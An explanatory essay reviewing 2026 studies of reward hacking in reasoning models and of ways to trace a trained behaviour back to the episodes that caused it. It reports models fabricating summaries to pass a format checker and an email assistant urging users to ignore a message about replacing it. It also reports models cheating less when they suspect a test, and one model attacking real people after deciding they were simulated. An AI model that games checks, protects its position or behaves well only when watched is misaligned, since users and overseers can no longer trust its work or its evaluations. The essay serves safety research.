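In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested finished language models for specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. They did not know how the developers had trained the models. They built eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a model has to summarize articles but finds one file empty, and the program that checks its answers looks only at their format. The model games the task if it invents a summary for that file.

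Two of the settings compare paired versions of a situation, much like the warehouse test. In one, an email assistant reads a colleague's suggestion to replace either the user's Slack assistant or the email assistant itself. Researchers measure how much more often the email assistant tells the user to ignore the message about its own replacement. Without the Slack version, a model that treats all such messages as unimportant would appear to be protecting its position.

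Every leading model in the study sometimes gamed its tasks in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the study's result about training is more useful. The team compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding fits the models' training, which was largely on code and mathematics. Some of the increase may be due to greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to cheat at it.

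Telling models not to use a particular trick reduced gaming in almost all of them but didn't eliminate it, and a developer who doesn't know the trick can't write that instruction. The tests showed that the models gamed and that gaming increased with training. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell from the finished models whether they had been rewarded for similar cheating in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to it. Answering that would have required the training environments and episodes.

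*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent models often suspect they are in a test. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), for example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment designed to tempt models, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

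A warehouse with no loading bay is odd enough that an agent built on a language model might well recognize it as a test, but bad behavior there is still informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In repeats of the test, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. The investigators recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

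### From a failure back to its cause

If the robot turns out to follow lamps, the developer can narrow the search by running the four-version test on saved versions of the agent. If one version delivers to unlit bays and the next doesn't, the episodes between them are the ones to examine. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes starting outside reviews this way, by giving reviewers only the data between two neighboring versions that behave differently. It also argues that a model's bad tendencies may be visible midway through training and hidden by the end. Testing saved versions can run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release, but inspecting the data exposes valuable company secrets. Apollo intends to carry out such reviews itself, so it has an interest in the idea.

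Searching the records takes the least work of any way to look for a cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Months later, OpenAI noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. It then compared stored training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

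The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy setting. OpenAI gave this reward only under that setting, but mentions without the setting rose by nearly the same proportion. The search came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. For the robot, a search would take a few days of staff time if the record contains rewards and stored pictures, and would be impossible if it doesn't. Such a search also finds only associations, so the suspect worlds may just have appeared at the same time as the real cause.

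Retraining without the suspect worlds is a stronger test. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used a bonus reward to train a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another, then retrained it without the episodes that had received the bonus. This reduced the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three pairs of runs, while leaving out the same number of random episodes had no effect.

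However, the retraining has to be repeated, because results vary by chance. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the planted behavior in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts, so a drop from 100% to 40% after a single retraining could be due to chance alone. An agent retrained in a world model also needs newly generated worlds, because a recording can't respond to different actions. Three runs with the suspect worlds and three without, at a million minutes each, would cost about $36 million at Genie 4's public price. Restarting from a version of the agent saved just before the lamps became a problem would cost far less.

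For a very simple agent, the developer can avoid running new episodes. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a simulated car whose knowledge was a table with a value for each action in each situation. From the starting table and a complete log, they could compute exactly what the final table would have been without any experiences they chose to leave out. The original car reached its destination from 33 of 40 starting points. When they left out the crashes and other hazards logged in the last stage of training, the car reached its destination from none of them. In 25 of the 47 individual decisions they examined, a single bad experience was enough to explain the choice. In one case, the car braked and steered left because driving straight had taken it off the road in episode 435.

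This recomputation holds the rest of the log fixed, but a car that had never left the road would have explored differently. It is also much easier with a table than with a neural network, where one update can affect behavior in many unrelated situations.

Training-data attribution tries to estimate the effect of each episode on a neural network without retraining. It typically compares the direction in which an episode pushed the network with the direction that would strengthen the behavior in question. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the developer must have kept suitable checkpoints and episodes, and the estimate may be wrong. In Nautiyal's experiment, the standard methods picked out the planted episodes more than four times as often as chance. Ranking training steps by the size of the push, with no reference to the behavior, did about as well, because the methods had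 mostly found the steps in which the network changed at all. Attempts to single out episodes within a step gave different results from run to run. A comparison restricted to the planted word was more consistent, which is promising, but it was tested on only one small model and one artificial behavior.

Attribution can also miss effects that build up over time. *BXRL* (2026) discusses a method that works within a single round of reinforcement learning, and notes that the method doesn't measure how an update changes the data the agent collects in later rounds. A robot that has begun to follow lamps meets more of them, so the method could trace the habit to a later batch of warehouses even though it began in an earlier one.
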